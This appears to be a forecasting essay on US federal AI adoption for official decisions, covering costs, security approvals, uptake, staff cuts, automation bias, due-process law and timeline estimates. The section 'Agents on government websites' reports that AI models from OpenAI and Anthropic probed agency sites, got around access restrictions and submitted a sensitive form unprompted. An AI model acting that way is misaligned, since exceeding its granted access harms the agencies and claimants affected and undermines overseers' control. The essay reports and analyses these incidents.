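HUD's project was not unusually expensive. According to GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026), the fund had invested about $1.03 billion in 68 projects by June 2025, an average of $15 million each, although not all of them moved systems to the cloud. Six of the projects that were expected to save money had finished by then, and four of those had missed their expected savings or were on course to miss them. Officials' explanations included higher-than-expected migration costs, according to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026).

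Some cloud projects go much faster. The U.S. Army moved its main financial system, which has 35,000 users in 71 countries, in five months. It had planned to take a year but wanted the system in the cloud before it prepared its end-of-year accounts. A determined agency can move a large system about as quickly as the Defense Department launched its AI platform, and some of AI's apparent speed comes from pressure from leaders.

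### What a licence costs now

The $1 price was temporary. GSA now calls AI "super intelligence", and its *Buy SI* price list, updated on 25 November 2026, still has three products at nominal prices: Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency until February 2027, and xAI's Grok at $0.42 and Perplexity at $0.25 until March. ChatGPT and Claude are now priced by the token, a small unit of text. Agencies get 50% off ChatGPT until December 2028 and 40% off Claude until January 2029.

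OpenAI charges no platform fee and requires no minimum order, so an agency can still start without a large budget request, though the cost rises with use. GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion while giving some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. That is about $400 an employee. If GSA measured the savings against ordinary prices, a year of access would have cost roughly $400 an employee without the deals.

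At half that price, access for HUD's 30,000 users would cost $6 million a year, so in a little over three years the agency would spend as much as it was awarded for its mainframe project. The licence is much cheaper to start, but the agency has to keep paying for as long as it uses it. A percentage discount also protects an agency only while the supplier keeps its list price steady.

### Faster security approval

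FedRAMP approved 49 services in fiscal 2024, MeriTalk reported. It approved nearly three times as many in fiscal 2025, with 131 by the standard route and 13 by a new one called 20x (FedRAMP, 2025). By July 2025, the average approval time had fallen from over a year to about five weeks, according to GSA (2025).

The new route accounts for only 9% of those approvals. Most of the increase was a one-off gain from clearing a backlog of nearly 90 services. FedRAMP put nearly all its staff on the backlog and narrowed the final review. Reviewers now check that agencies have the information to judge a service's risks, and no longer try to eliminate every risk. The five weeks also cover only the last stage. Before the changes, FedRAMP expected the whole process to take a new provider two to three years, even after it found an agency sponsor.

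The 20x route may bring a more lasting improvement. A provider doesn't need a sponsor, and it demonstrates its security largely through automated checks instead of long written descriptions. GSA (2025) announced in August 2025 that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers. FedRAMP (2026) reported that the pilot for services holding moderately sensitive data opened on 18 November 2025 and received 14 qualifying submissions. The first approvals came on 6 March 2026, about three and a half months after the pilot opened.

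Perplexity was the first company to pass the finished version of FedRAMP 20x at roughly the old moderate level, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. ChatGPT already had a pilot approval at that level, and nearly 100 other products had started the process. GAO reported that about 76% of the approvals agencies held in April 2023 were at the moderate level, so the faster route covers the kind of service agencies use most.

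No service had a 20x approval at the high level. FedRAMP had planned a high-level pilot for the summer of 2026. It had also expected to open 20x to the public by the end of March, but the final rules came out in the summer. For the most sensitive case files, a forecaster should assume the standard route, which takes longer to prepare for.

Some of the security review has moved to the agencies. FedRAMP has lost staff, and former employees told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp. It relies heavily on outside assessors paid by the companies under review. GSA says the programme has strengthened its oversight and that its job is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions about risk, but a small agency may lack the staff to make those decisions well. If an approved AI service suffered a serious breach, FedRAMP would probably tighten its reviews and lose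 some of the speed it has gained.

### How quickly staff have taken it up

Gallup surveys found that 17% of public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2023, 28% a year later and 43% in the last quarter of 2025 (Makridis, *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*). The figures cover the whole public sector, including state employees.

The log-odds of those shares rose by about 0.52 a year, double the cloud's central rate of 0.25. The pace slowed from 0.64 in the first year to 0.44 over the next year and a half, but even at the slower rate, more than half of public employees would be using AI by the end of 2026. However, someone who asks a chatbot three questions a year counts as a user, and only 21% used AI daily or several times a week.

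Makridis attributes the growth partly to cheap tools that need little training, which employees can try without waiting for a formal programme. Support from managers still matters. In public organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees with strong support use it frequently, compared with 37% of those with little.

The clearest case of fast uptake is GenAI.mil, a Defense Department platform that gives staff commercial AI models for unclassified work. It opened on 9 December 2025, about five months after President Trump called for faster AI development. The department's AI users rose from 80,000 that month to 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). By the end of August, the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian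 workers access* (2026).

Growth was fastest at the start. MeriTalk reported one million unique users after two months, an average of 500,000 a month. If the later counts measure the same thing, the platform gained about 125,000 a month until mid-June and 80,000 a month after that. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said 1.5 million people used AI "every day", but a count of unique users includes people who logged in once. His examples were drafting job descriptions and a report to Congress, both Level 1 work. About 50,000 people, or one user in thirty, had signed up for training, which had a waiting list.

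More people in government have access to AI tools than use them. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under GSA's AI deals, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in* (2026). OpenAI reported just over a million users, including those in state and local governments. In a Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals said they had used AI tools their organisation had not approved, much as offices once used cloud services without FedRAMP approval.

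### What the licence leaves out

With a chatbot licence, an examiner can upload one file at a time, but a system that scores every incoming claim has to read the case database, which may sit on a mainframe like HUD's. The agency then has to do some of the work that a move to the cloud would require, such as cleaning up old records, building a connection and getting approval to send the data out.

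AI projects cost far more than the licences alone. The State Department received $18.2 million from the Technology Modernization Fund to use generative AI in diplomacy, nearly as much as HUD received to move five critical systems. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts 1,743 new federal contracts that mentioned AI between September 2023 and March 2026, with $7.2 billion committed, or about $4 million each. Defense dominates that total, so a better guide for civilian agencies is Health and Human Services, which had 134 contracts worth up to $138 million, about $1 million each. The search also picked up contracts where AI may have been a minor part of the work.

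Agencies usually need outside help to get a system into use. Brookings found that contractors worked on 72% of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies described the development. Among uses not yet deployed, contractors and agency staff had roughly equal shares. Either agencies can build prototypes but not finished systems, or their newer projects rely more on their own staff. More than half of the entries give no details about development, so the 72% may not hold for those.

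Testing an AI system takes staff time that the licence fee doesn't cover. If an agency expects the system to get 10% of claims wrong and wants to measure the rate to within two percentage points, examiners would have to decide about 860 claims without seeing the AI's answers. At two hours a claim, that would take about 1,700 hours, most of one person's working year. The agency should repeat at least part of the test when the supplier changes the model, and a major change can also trigger a new security assessment. If the agency wants to survey claimants about the system, it may first need OMB's approval, which takes six to nine months.

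Widespread use of AI can leave an office's procedures mostly unchanged. In February 2026, 28% of all US employees said they used AI at least a few times a week, but Gallup (2026) found limited evidence that it had fundamentally changed how organisations work. In government, AI may help an examiner draft a letter faster without changing how the agency decides the claim.

### Dependence on suppliers and new contract terms

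Introductory offers have left agencies paying higher fees before. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered the government $150 million in technical services and a free security upgrade. ProPublica found that the upgrade effectively locked agencies in. Changing supplier after the trial would have been costly and disruptive, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees. Microsoft says its only goal was to meet an urgent government request.

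Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, expects the AI deals to create a similar dependence through habit. Staff build projects and routines around one chatbot, and moving them is tedious even when a rival offers the same features. As of August 2026, GSA had published no plan for the deals due to expire at the end of September, so agencies were growing used to the chatbots without knowing what they would cost next.

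The new discounts were milder than the worst outcome Tillipman described, and competition among several suppliers should limit how far any of them can raise prices. The Defense Department also replaced Claude in about seven months. Dependence will probably be stronger at Levels 2 and 3, where a replacement needs new testing. Dependence makes AI use harder to reverse once it starts, but it also leaves less money for the next project.

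Around the end of September 2026, GSA also issued a standard AI clause for suppliers' contracts. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’* that the clause protects both the data the government enters and information about how it uses a system. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. They must also hand over, on request, documentation and testing methods related to an executive order against politically biased AI. The government can check language models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause's critics consider vague.

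The final version dropped most of an earlier draft's rules on bias, and civil liberties groups and procurement experts generally preferred it to the draft. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of the final version could keep technology companies out of the market. Legal review of the clause may add a few weeks to a purchase. The clause could save time at Levels 2 and 3 if agencies use the suppliers' test documents in their own testing, but the requirement to provide those documents concerns bias, and agencies would still need to test on their own cases.

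### How much faster at each level

A speed factor is the time a cloud project takes divided by the time an AI project takes to reach first routine use. The cloud baseline is 18 months for the budget and 24 for the migration. The budget times for Levels 2 and 3 are assumptions, based on a $1 million contract being easier to fit into an existing budget than a $15 million one. The installation times come from actual systems.

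| Project | Budget (months) | Installation (months) | Factor, installation only | Factor with budget | Factor to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud migration | 18 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level 1 | 0 | 5 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Level 2 | 6 | 16 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Level 3 | 9 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

For Level 1, the five months run from Trump's directive to the launch of GenAI.mil. The free first year and the existing security approvals also support a large factor. A range of 3 to 10 is reasonable because few agencies will push as hard as the Defense Department did. Compared with the Army's migration, which also took five months, AI would have had no speed advantage.

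The 16 months for Level 2 is roughly midway between the time it took to build the Dutch benefit scores (less than a year) and Social Security's disability model (about two years). Both agencies could use records they already held, and so could most agencies adding a score to their own cases. The safeguards required for high-impact AI, which applied to neither system, would lengthen the work, while modern models would shorten it. A range of 1 to 3 years allows for both.

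The evidence for Level 3 is thinnest. Michigan's unemployment system took about two years and wrongly accused a huge number of people, so a careful agency might well need longer. The Medicare pilot launched about six months after it was announced, although its Ohio contractor warned that its software was not ready. The factor is slightly above the average of the two calculations because of the pilot's speed. A range of 0.8 to 2 covers these cases. If Levels 2 and 3 both needed the full 18 months of budgeting, their factors would fall to about 1.2 and 1.0.

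Level 4 should have a factor of 1. It needs the same connections as Level 3 and at least as much testing, and cheaper installation does not shorten the time it takes to settle whether software may decide alone.

These factors apply only to the time before first routine use, so a forecaster shouldn't multiply the cloud's yearly growth rate by six to predict how AI will spread afterwards. Gallup's figures support doubling that rate at Level 1. At Levels 2 and 3, a forecaster should use the cloud rate unchanged, because Veterans Affairs, the best-documented agency with many such systems, increased its deployed uses by only 6% in 2025.

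## AI agents, fewer staff and the duty to decide

When an office receives more files than its staff can read, a function can drift to Level 4 without any official approving the change.

### How review disappears

Suppose an office decides 1,000 cases a day, and software scores each one before a person looks at it (Level 2). The office has 20 reviewers who work eight-hour days and need ten minutes to check a case, so they can check 960 cases a day, or 96%. If the office loses half its reviewers while its cases double, the remaining ten can check 480 of 2,000 cases, or 24%.

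share checked = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (cases × minutes per case)

| Reviewers | Cases a day | Share checked at 10 minutes each | Minutes per case if staff check all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 96% | 9.6 |
| 17.3 (the cut at Social Security) | 1,000 | 83% | 8.3 |
| 14.8 (the cut at Treasury) | 1,000 | 71% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 48% | 4.8 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 24% | 2.4 |

In the last row, the office could let its backlog grow by 1,520 cases a day, reaching 380,000 in a working year. It could spend 2.4 minutes on every file, but that is too little time to read the records, so staff would rely on the software's recommendation (Level 3). Or it could use the score to choose which 24% of cases a person reads and send out the other 76% unread, which is Level 4 for those cases.

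A manager can make either of the last two changes with an email about workload, and the software's entry in the AI use case inventory may stay the same.

### Fewer people to check

Federal agencies have made large staff cuts, though few have lost half their workforce. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) found that civilian staff at 22 large agencies fell by 11.3% between December 2024 and January 2026. Treasury, which includes the IRS, shrank by 26.1%, Agriculture by 17.7% and Social Security by 13.7%, while Homeland Security barely shrank. Over that period, 8,146 employees left Social Security, and the agency hired 91.

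These figures cover whole agencies, not just the people who decide cases. *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (Haddad, 2026) uses government personnel data to look at particular jobs. About 2,600 claims examiners have left Veterans Affairs since January 2025, and the department has hired 19. The IRS lost 31% of its tax examiners in 2025. Treasury has started hiring tax examiners again, but 821 of the 822 hired this year are on temporary or fixed-term appointments, so less experienced people will check the software's output.

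GAO's count also leaves out contractors, who may have taken over some of the work. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Roisman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 roundtable where one participant expected contractors to automate the most, while core government roles would still need "a human in the chair". Medicare's prior approval pilot, where companies review the requests, fits that prediction.

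Some officials now say they lack the resources to keep people involved. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, who told a conference in October 2026 that "we just don't have the resources anymore". Rojas would let agents run without a person only on well-monitored networks and with minimal privileges. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep people in the loop, speaking at the same event. Rojas was talking about AI tasks in general, so his remark shows the pressure on agencies but isn't a policy for deciding cases.

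### More cases arriving

AI also makes it easier for the public to create work for agencies. The best evidence comes from Freedom of Information Act requests for government records. Federal agencies received a record 1.7 million of these last year, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026). David Cuillier, a researcher at the University of Florida, concluded that at least 29% of the requests the Education Department received in July were written partly or entirely with AI, up from almost none before 2025.

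AI can also make each request slower to answer. *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from the ICO, Britain's information rights regulator, reports complaints from records staff that AI-written requests can be very long, repetitive and wider in scope.

So far the main result in the United States has been a longer queue of FOIA requests. The federal backlog reached a record in fiscal 2025, and a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. AI-written requests probably explain little of that delay, because they were only starting to appear that year. The department also lost almost half its staff between the end of 2024 and January 2026.

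Citing the Washington Post, Yildirim (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover* that Interior and Justice are using AI tools to black out exempt passages in records requested under FOIA, and that Customs and Border Protection is acquiring one. A requester can appeal but can't see what the tool removed.

Governments have other ways to cope with more requests. One New York county hired a paralegal after its requests doubled. California passed a law declaring that AI systems are not members of the public, and Indiana now lets agencies refuse requests they suspect are data scraping.

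Benefits offices may not see the same surge. A company can send 180,000 records requests a year, as two data firms do, but one person can't file disability pension claims in such numbers. Appeals are more likely to rise, because claimants who would once have given up can now have a chatbot write the letter. Pennsylvania's records office expects about 6,000 appeals this year, up from roughly 3,000 in 2021. A similar rise in benefit appeals would take reviewers away from first decisions, but careless refusals would also cost agencies more.

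### How often people catch a wrong recommendation

Even a checked case gets little protection if the reviewer misses the software's mistakes. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges, some with a computer aid that told them when to act. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it. When the aid did not report a problem, they noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid.

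Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%. Some would have erred without any suggestion, but far too few to explain the drop. If caseworkers respond the same way, replacing long-serving examiners with temporary ones will weaken review even where the number of reviewers recovers.

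*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a more reassuring result from three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. So officials may not be unusually trusting of software, but the study doesn't show that they spot bad advice from either source.

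The radiologists' figures allow a rough estimate of the errors in the staffing example. Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 45% of the errors they see. With 20 reviewers and 1,000 cases a day, about 57 wrong decisions would get through daily, compared with about 178 with ten reviewers and 2,000 cases. The error rate would rise from 5.7% to 8.9%, so people who see only the overall figures might not notice that review has mostly stopped. An office could catch more errors by sending reviewers the cases where the software's confidence is lowest.

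### What AI agents do in agencies now

A chatbot helps with the file an employee has opened, while an AI agent can work through a queue of files by itself. Most federal AI agents so far answer questions or prepare work. Robles (2026), in *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month*, reported that the airport security agency's assistant resolves 96% of inquiries without passing them to staff, but answering a traveller's question is not a consequential decision. The figure comes from the supplier, Salesforce.

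FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent works on tax returns that other software has already flagged. The agent reads what the taxpayer sends back, summarises it, builds the case and gives it to an employee who is then "really ready to make a decision". Jim Clifford, the official in charge, said people would always make the judgments and gave no date for wider use.

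The agent officially only prepares files, but it saves time because the employee no longer reads the taxpayer's pages. Reading them all would remove most of that saving, and an employee who relied on the summary instead would probably fail the personnel office's test of independent review. The more time such a tool saves, the more likely it is to be working at Level 3.

*New TMF investments* (Will, 2026) describes three projects that the government's Technology Modernization Fund announced around the end of September. Two of them, $17.3 million for agents at the State Department and $3.8 million for AI that sorts airline complaints at the Transportation Department, come with a promise that a person will review every automated decision. The third, a $10 million project at the Agriculture Department, will use AI to find applications that qualify for the fastest environmental review. The fund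 expects it to process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time". The article mentions no promise of human review for this project, and it is hard to see how a person could read an application that quickly. The fund expects the project to save 1.8 million hours of labour a year, roughly the work of 1,000 people, at a department that lost about 16,000 employees.

### Agents on government websites

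In autumn 2026 two AI companies reported that their models had done things on government websites that nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI's September disclosure came a month after former officials had warned that autonomous agents might accidentally intrude on government systems, according to *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An Associated Press story in Education Week, *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026), identified the Education Department's civil rights office as a target.

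In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude getting around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website, among other actions. Some cases involved federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it had briefed the White House. The disclosure led the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

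These incidents show a kind of failure that cloud services never had. An agent told to finish a case might look for a way around a permission it lacks, and with write access it could change a claimant's record in the process. The incidents don't show how an agent would behave inside a benefits office, because the companies' models were acting from outside the agencies, during tests or internal work.

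The incidents haven't stopped the projects, but they will probably lead agencies to give agents fewer permissions, as Rojas suggested, and to keep people in charge of the final step. The Technology Modernization Fund announced its awards within days of the OpenAI disclosure, and the IRS described its pilot about seven weeks later.

### What the law requires of a decision

AI that decides claims must satisfy the law on official decisions, a test that cloud projects never faced.

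The Constitution bars governments from taking property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court treats a benefit that someone already receives by right as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court required officials to give a person a hearing with an impartial decision-maker before stopping their welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it let Social Security stop disability payments first and hold the hearing afterwards. Courts now weigh what the person could lose, how often the procedure produces mistakes that another safeguard would prevent, and what that safeguard would cost the government.

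An automated first decision can pass this test if the person gets a prompt hearing before a human official. An agency that has measured its software's errors on its own cases will find the second factor much easier to argue. The Court has never settled whether first-time applicants for a benefit have the same protection as current recipients.

Agencies must also give reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires an agency to briefly state its grounds when it denies a written application, and it lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time. An agency that could offer only an unexplained score from an AI system would probably lose in court. This requirement now slows the adoption of AI less than it used to, because a language model can write plausible reasons for almost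 any outcome.

To challenge those reasons, a claimant would want to see what the model produced and what the official changed, but that may be impossible. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that guidance requires agencies to preserve some AI material but not all of it, with no single rule for all cases.

The firmest limits on Level 4 are statutes that specify who must act. The Social Security Act bars a first decision on a disability claim until the agency has made "every reasonable effort" to have a qualified physician, psychiatrist or psychologist complete the medical part of the review. Immigration law requires an immigration judge to conduct removal proceedings. An agency can't remove these requirements with a memo, although "every reasonable effort" leaves some room for an agency that is short of doctors.

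Congress has also written the opposite rule in tax law. A supervisor must personally approve most IRS penalties in writing, but not those that software calculates automatically. In *Walquist v. Commissioner* (2019), the Tax Court applied that exception to a penalty that a computer program had imposed with no examiner involved.

The Supreme Court has also allowed fixed rules to replace individual judgment. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), it let Social Security use a published table to determine whether jobs existed that a claimant could do. The agency had adopted the table through public rulemaking, and claimants could still argue that it didn't fit them. A learned model that changes with each update is much harder to publish and debate through that process, so the ruling supports automation based on fixed rules more than it supports AI.

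### What courts have done about software

Most rulings concern scoring tools or formulas that predate language models. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court permitted Level 2 use by letting judges consider a secret risk score when sentencing, provided the score didn't determine the sentence. The same year, a federal judge found that Idaho had violated due process by using an unreliable formula to set care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2022, Michigan's Supreme Court let people sue the state for damages after its unemployment software had wrongly accused them of fraud.

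In a more recent case, over cancelled humanities grants, court filings showed that DOGE staff had asked ChatGPT whether grant descriptions related to diversity programmes and had used the answers to help choose which grants to end. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled against the government because the cancellations punished recipients for their viewpoints. A person applying the same test would also have broken the law, so the ruling does little to settle whether an agency may rely on a chatbot to apply a lawful test.

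Courts also tend to act late. Michigan's fraud software and Australia's Robodebt both ran for years, and the law did more to end them than to delay their introduction. Forecasters should therefore treat legal risk mainly as lowering the chance that a Level 4 system stays in use, and should predict a later first use only where a statute requires a person to act.

### Where the law binds hardest

The law restricts refusals at Level 4 the most, especially where a statute requires a named official or a doctor. It restricts approvals much less, because someone who receives a benefit has no reason to sue. For example, a statute makes the Secretary of Veterans Affairs responsible for deciding benefit claims and allows delegation to officers and employees, yet the department's software has granted some death claims by itself since 2020. At Level 2, courts have mostly accepted scores as long as an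 official can depart from them.

Workload has the opposite effect, but the evidence for it is uneven. The staff cuts are well documented, and by themselves they would reduce the share of cases checked in the example from 96% to between 71% and 83%. The fall to 24% also requires the number of cases to double, and only records offices have seen an increase close to that. Most benefits and tax offices would more likely respond by spending less time on each file.

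Most functions that move beyond Level 2 will therefore probably stop at Level 3, because staff shortages make Level 2 hard to sustain and the law makes it risky to use Level 4 for refusals. Approvals, and penalties that Congress has exempted from sign-off, are the main exceptions.

### A signature that changes little

Critics object that if a signature is enough to satisfy the law, the law doesn't protect people in practice. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the private insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 refusals in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said its system was meant to speed up payments to doctors. At 1.2 seconds each, one reviewer could sign 24,000 refusals in an eight-hour day, so requiring a signature doesn't necessarily limit how many cases the software decides.

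Courts rarely examine whether the official who signed a decision actually made it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court discouraged judges from questioning officials about how they reached a decision, and a challenger now usually needs strong evidence of bad faith to do so. The personnel office's functional test is stricter, but agencies apply it to themselves.

The objection is largely right about Level 3, although a signature still has some value. It identifies an official an inspector can discipline, and it keeps people on staff who know how to decide a case. A promise of human review can also become enforceable. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let patients pursue a contract claim against UnitedHealth, which runs private Medicare plans, because its documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The patients allege that an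 algorithm effectively made those decisions.

An agency could show that its staff check the software's recommendations before signing by recording how long each review takes and testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong recommendations planted in the files. A low override rate doesn't show this on its own, because the software may be accurate or nobody may be checking. If reviewers sign within seconds and miss the planted errors, a forecaster should put the office at Level 3 and shouldn't assume a court will move it back to Level 2.

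## Estimating the timelines

A forecaster can combine the cloud record, the speed factors, the legal limits and the rate of policy reversals into a date. The calculation covers one type of decision at one level, and it estimates how long an agency needs to reach first routine use:

time needed = (cloud lag / speed factor + time for law and review) × reversal multiplier

The cloud lag is 42 months, 18 for the budget and 24 for the migration. The forecaster applies the multiplier last because a change of policy can interrupt a legal review as easily as an installation. The forecaster then adds the resulting duration to the start date and compares that duration with how long older decision software took. Use in half of all cases comes later and needs its own estimate.

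The dates below apply only to software that learns from data. Programs that follow fixed rules already work at Level 4 in some veterans' claims and tax audits.

### Disability claims at Level 3

The worked example is the first decision on a Social Security disability claim. The Social Security Administration processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026). At Level 3, software would recommend approving or denying a claim, and a state examiner would sign the decision after reading little of the medical file.

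The starting date is the hardest number to choose. In October 2024 the agency began a $1.98 million upgrade of its claims software, including IMAGEN, a tool that finds key evidence in medical records. According to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, the upgrade should give examiners feedback and decision support. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025) says the agency was also considering generative AI to help write decisions. As described, none of these tools recommends an outcome. The agency's older model for spotting strong claims learned from application forms (Social Security Administration, 2024), so it does not provide a quicker route to a Level 3 system, which would have to weigh the medical evidence.

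Work on a Level 3 system began in October 2024 if the system is developed from the current upgrade, and will begin in January 2029 if officials wait for the next president. The calculation starts from December 2026 because it is close to the midpoint.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud lag | 18 + 24 | 42 months |
| Speed factor for Level 3 | 42 / 1.2 | 35 months |
| Law and review | 35 + 12 | 47 months |
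| Reversal multiplier | 47 × 1.1 | 51.7 months |
| Date of first routine use | December 2026 + 51.7 months | March 2031 |

The 12 months for law and review are an assumption. They allow three months to test the system on claims that examiners decide separately, six to agree on new procedures with the state offices, and three to train staff and rewrite the notices that claimants receive. The agency can't skip the states, because the Social Security Act directs it to use their offices for first decisions. A doctor must normally complete the medical part of those decisions. The multiplier of 1.1 suits a civilian agency that could buy a similar model from several suppliers.

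Older decision systems suggest an earlier date than the formula does. An agency that wants to keep its system could reasonably take two years to go from approval to full use, so approval today would mean routine use by December 2028. That date is optimistic, since nobody has announced an approval. It is also not fully independent of the formula, because the Level 3 speed factor already draws on Michigan's two years. Giving the formula two-thirds of the weight and the older systems one-third produces an estimate of 42.5 months, or June 2030.

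Workload could bring the date forward, but the evidence is mixed. The agency has lost almost 14% of its staff, and its files are slow to read. The National Academy of Social Insurance reported that one person's records can exceed 1,000 pages and that about 80% of the material has no standard structure.

Yet the queue has shrunk. The agency's commissioner told Congress that pending first claims had fallen from over 1.26 million in June 2024 to 862,000 in May 2026 (Bisignano, 2026, *Statement for the Record*). The average wait fell from 233 days to 184. The Washington Examiner put the queue at 830,000 in early March, so progress had stalled by the spring. Some of the earlier fall may reflect claims that people never made, since Fortune (2026) found that changes at the agency had made benefits much harder to get. The examiners are under less pressure to sign without reading than the staff cuts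 alone would imply, but they still have a target of 140 days for fiscal 2027.

### Which number matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values.

| Input | Central value | Values tried | Change in the date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of work | December 2026 | October 2024; January 2029 | −26; +25 |
| Law and review | 12 months | 0; 36 months | −13; +26 |
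| Speed factor | 1.2 | 2; 0.8 | −15; +19 |
| Reversal multiplier | 1.1 | 1.0; 1.4 | −5; +14 |

The starting date affects the estimate most, followed by law and review, which depend much more on choices by officials, judges and Congress than on how good the software is.

Assuming that each pair of values marks roughly the 10th and 90th percentiles and that the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of the squares, or 33 months on the early side and 43 on the late side. Applied to March 2031, that gives a range of mid-2028 to late 2034. Adding the older systems moves all these dates about nine months earlier. The final 80% range is 2027 to 2037. It extends further at the late end because the method could be wrong in a way its inputs don't capture, for example if Congress barred the agency from using recommendations at all.

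### From the first claims to half of them

Half of the agency's claims would be about 1.15 million a year. Suppose routine use begins at 5% of claims, or 115,000 a year, which is close to what the quick disability process handles. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94 and those of 50% are 0, so if the log-odds rose by 0.25 a year, as they did for cloud computing, the share would take 11.8 years to reach half. Older decision systems that a single agency controlled reached half within about two years.

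Disability claims fall between these two cases. The Social Security Administration sets the policy and provides the funding, but the National Academy of Social Insurance found significant variation among the state offices, and only some of their examiners used IMAGEN. The agency can also centralise work. In 2026 it announced that it would move its periodic medical reviews of people already receiving benefits from the states to a federal site. The geometric mean of 2 and 11.8 years, which is 4.9 years, is a fair compromise between numbers that differ so much.

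The estimate also has to allow for the chance that the government withdraws the system. If that chance is 20% and a withdrawal causes a five-year delay, the average delay is one year. Half of claims would then reach Level 3 about six years after first use, in 2036. The range runs from 2030 to beyond 2050.

Level 4 is much further off. Bisignano promised lawmakers in June 2025 that "every one of the decisions will be made by a human assisted by AI", MeriTalk reported. According to Advocator, he has since repeated that AI will never be the final decision maker on disability. A human signature on each decision would satisfy that promise, so the promise rules out Level 4 but not Level 3. If work on Level 4 began in January 2029 and needed five years of legal change, the formula gives (42 + 60) × 1.1, or about 112 months, so the work would finish in 2038.

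The first Level 4 decisions would almost certainly be approvals. A system that only approves claims could never handle half of them, because the agency approves fewer than half at the first stage. Reaching half would require automatic denials, which the law restricts most.

### The other six functions

A function such as tax or policing contains many kinds of decisions, so a forecast date means little unless it refers to a specific kind. The table below names one decision for each function and gives the inputs for Level 3.

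| Decision | Start of work | Law and review (months) | Multiplier | First use | Years to half | Input that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits: disability claims | December 2026 | 12 | 1.1 | June 2030 | 6 | Starting date |
| Health care: Medicare approval requests | January 2026 | Pilot running | Not used | 2027 | 5 | What the contractors' software does |
| Policing: whom to arrest | December 2027 | 48 | 1.1 | July 2035 | 13 | Law and review |
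| Immigration: applications to enter or stay | December 2027 | 12 | 1.1 | June 2031 | 7 | Starting date |
| Tax: audits of individual returns | January 2026 | 6 | 1.1 | March 2029 | 5 | Starting date |
| Regulation: which rules to repeal | July 2025 | 24 | 1.1 | December 2029 | 13 | Whether staff check the list |
| Defence: whom or what to strike | February 2024 | 24 | 1.3 | June 2030 | 10 | Military policy |

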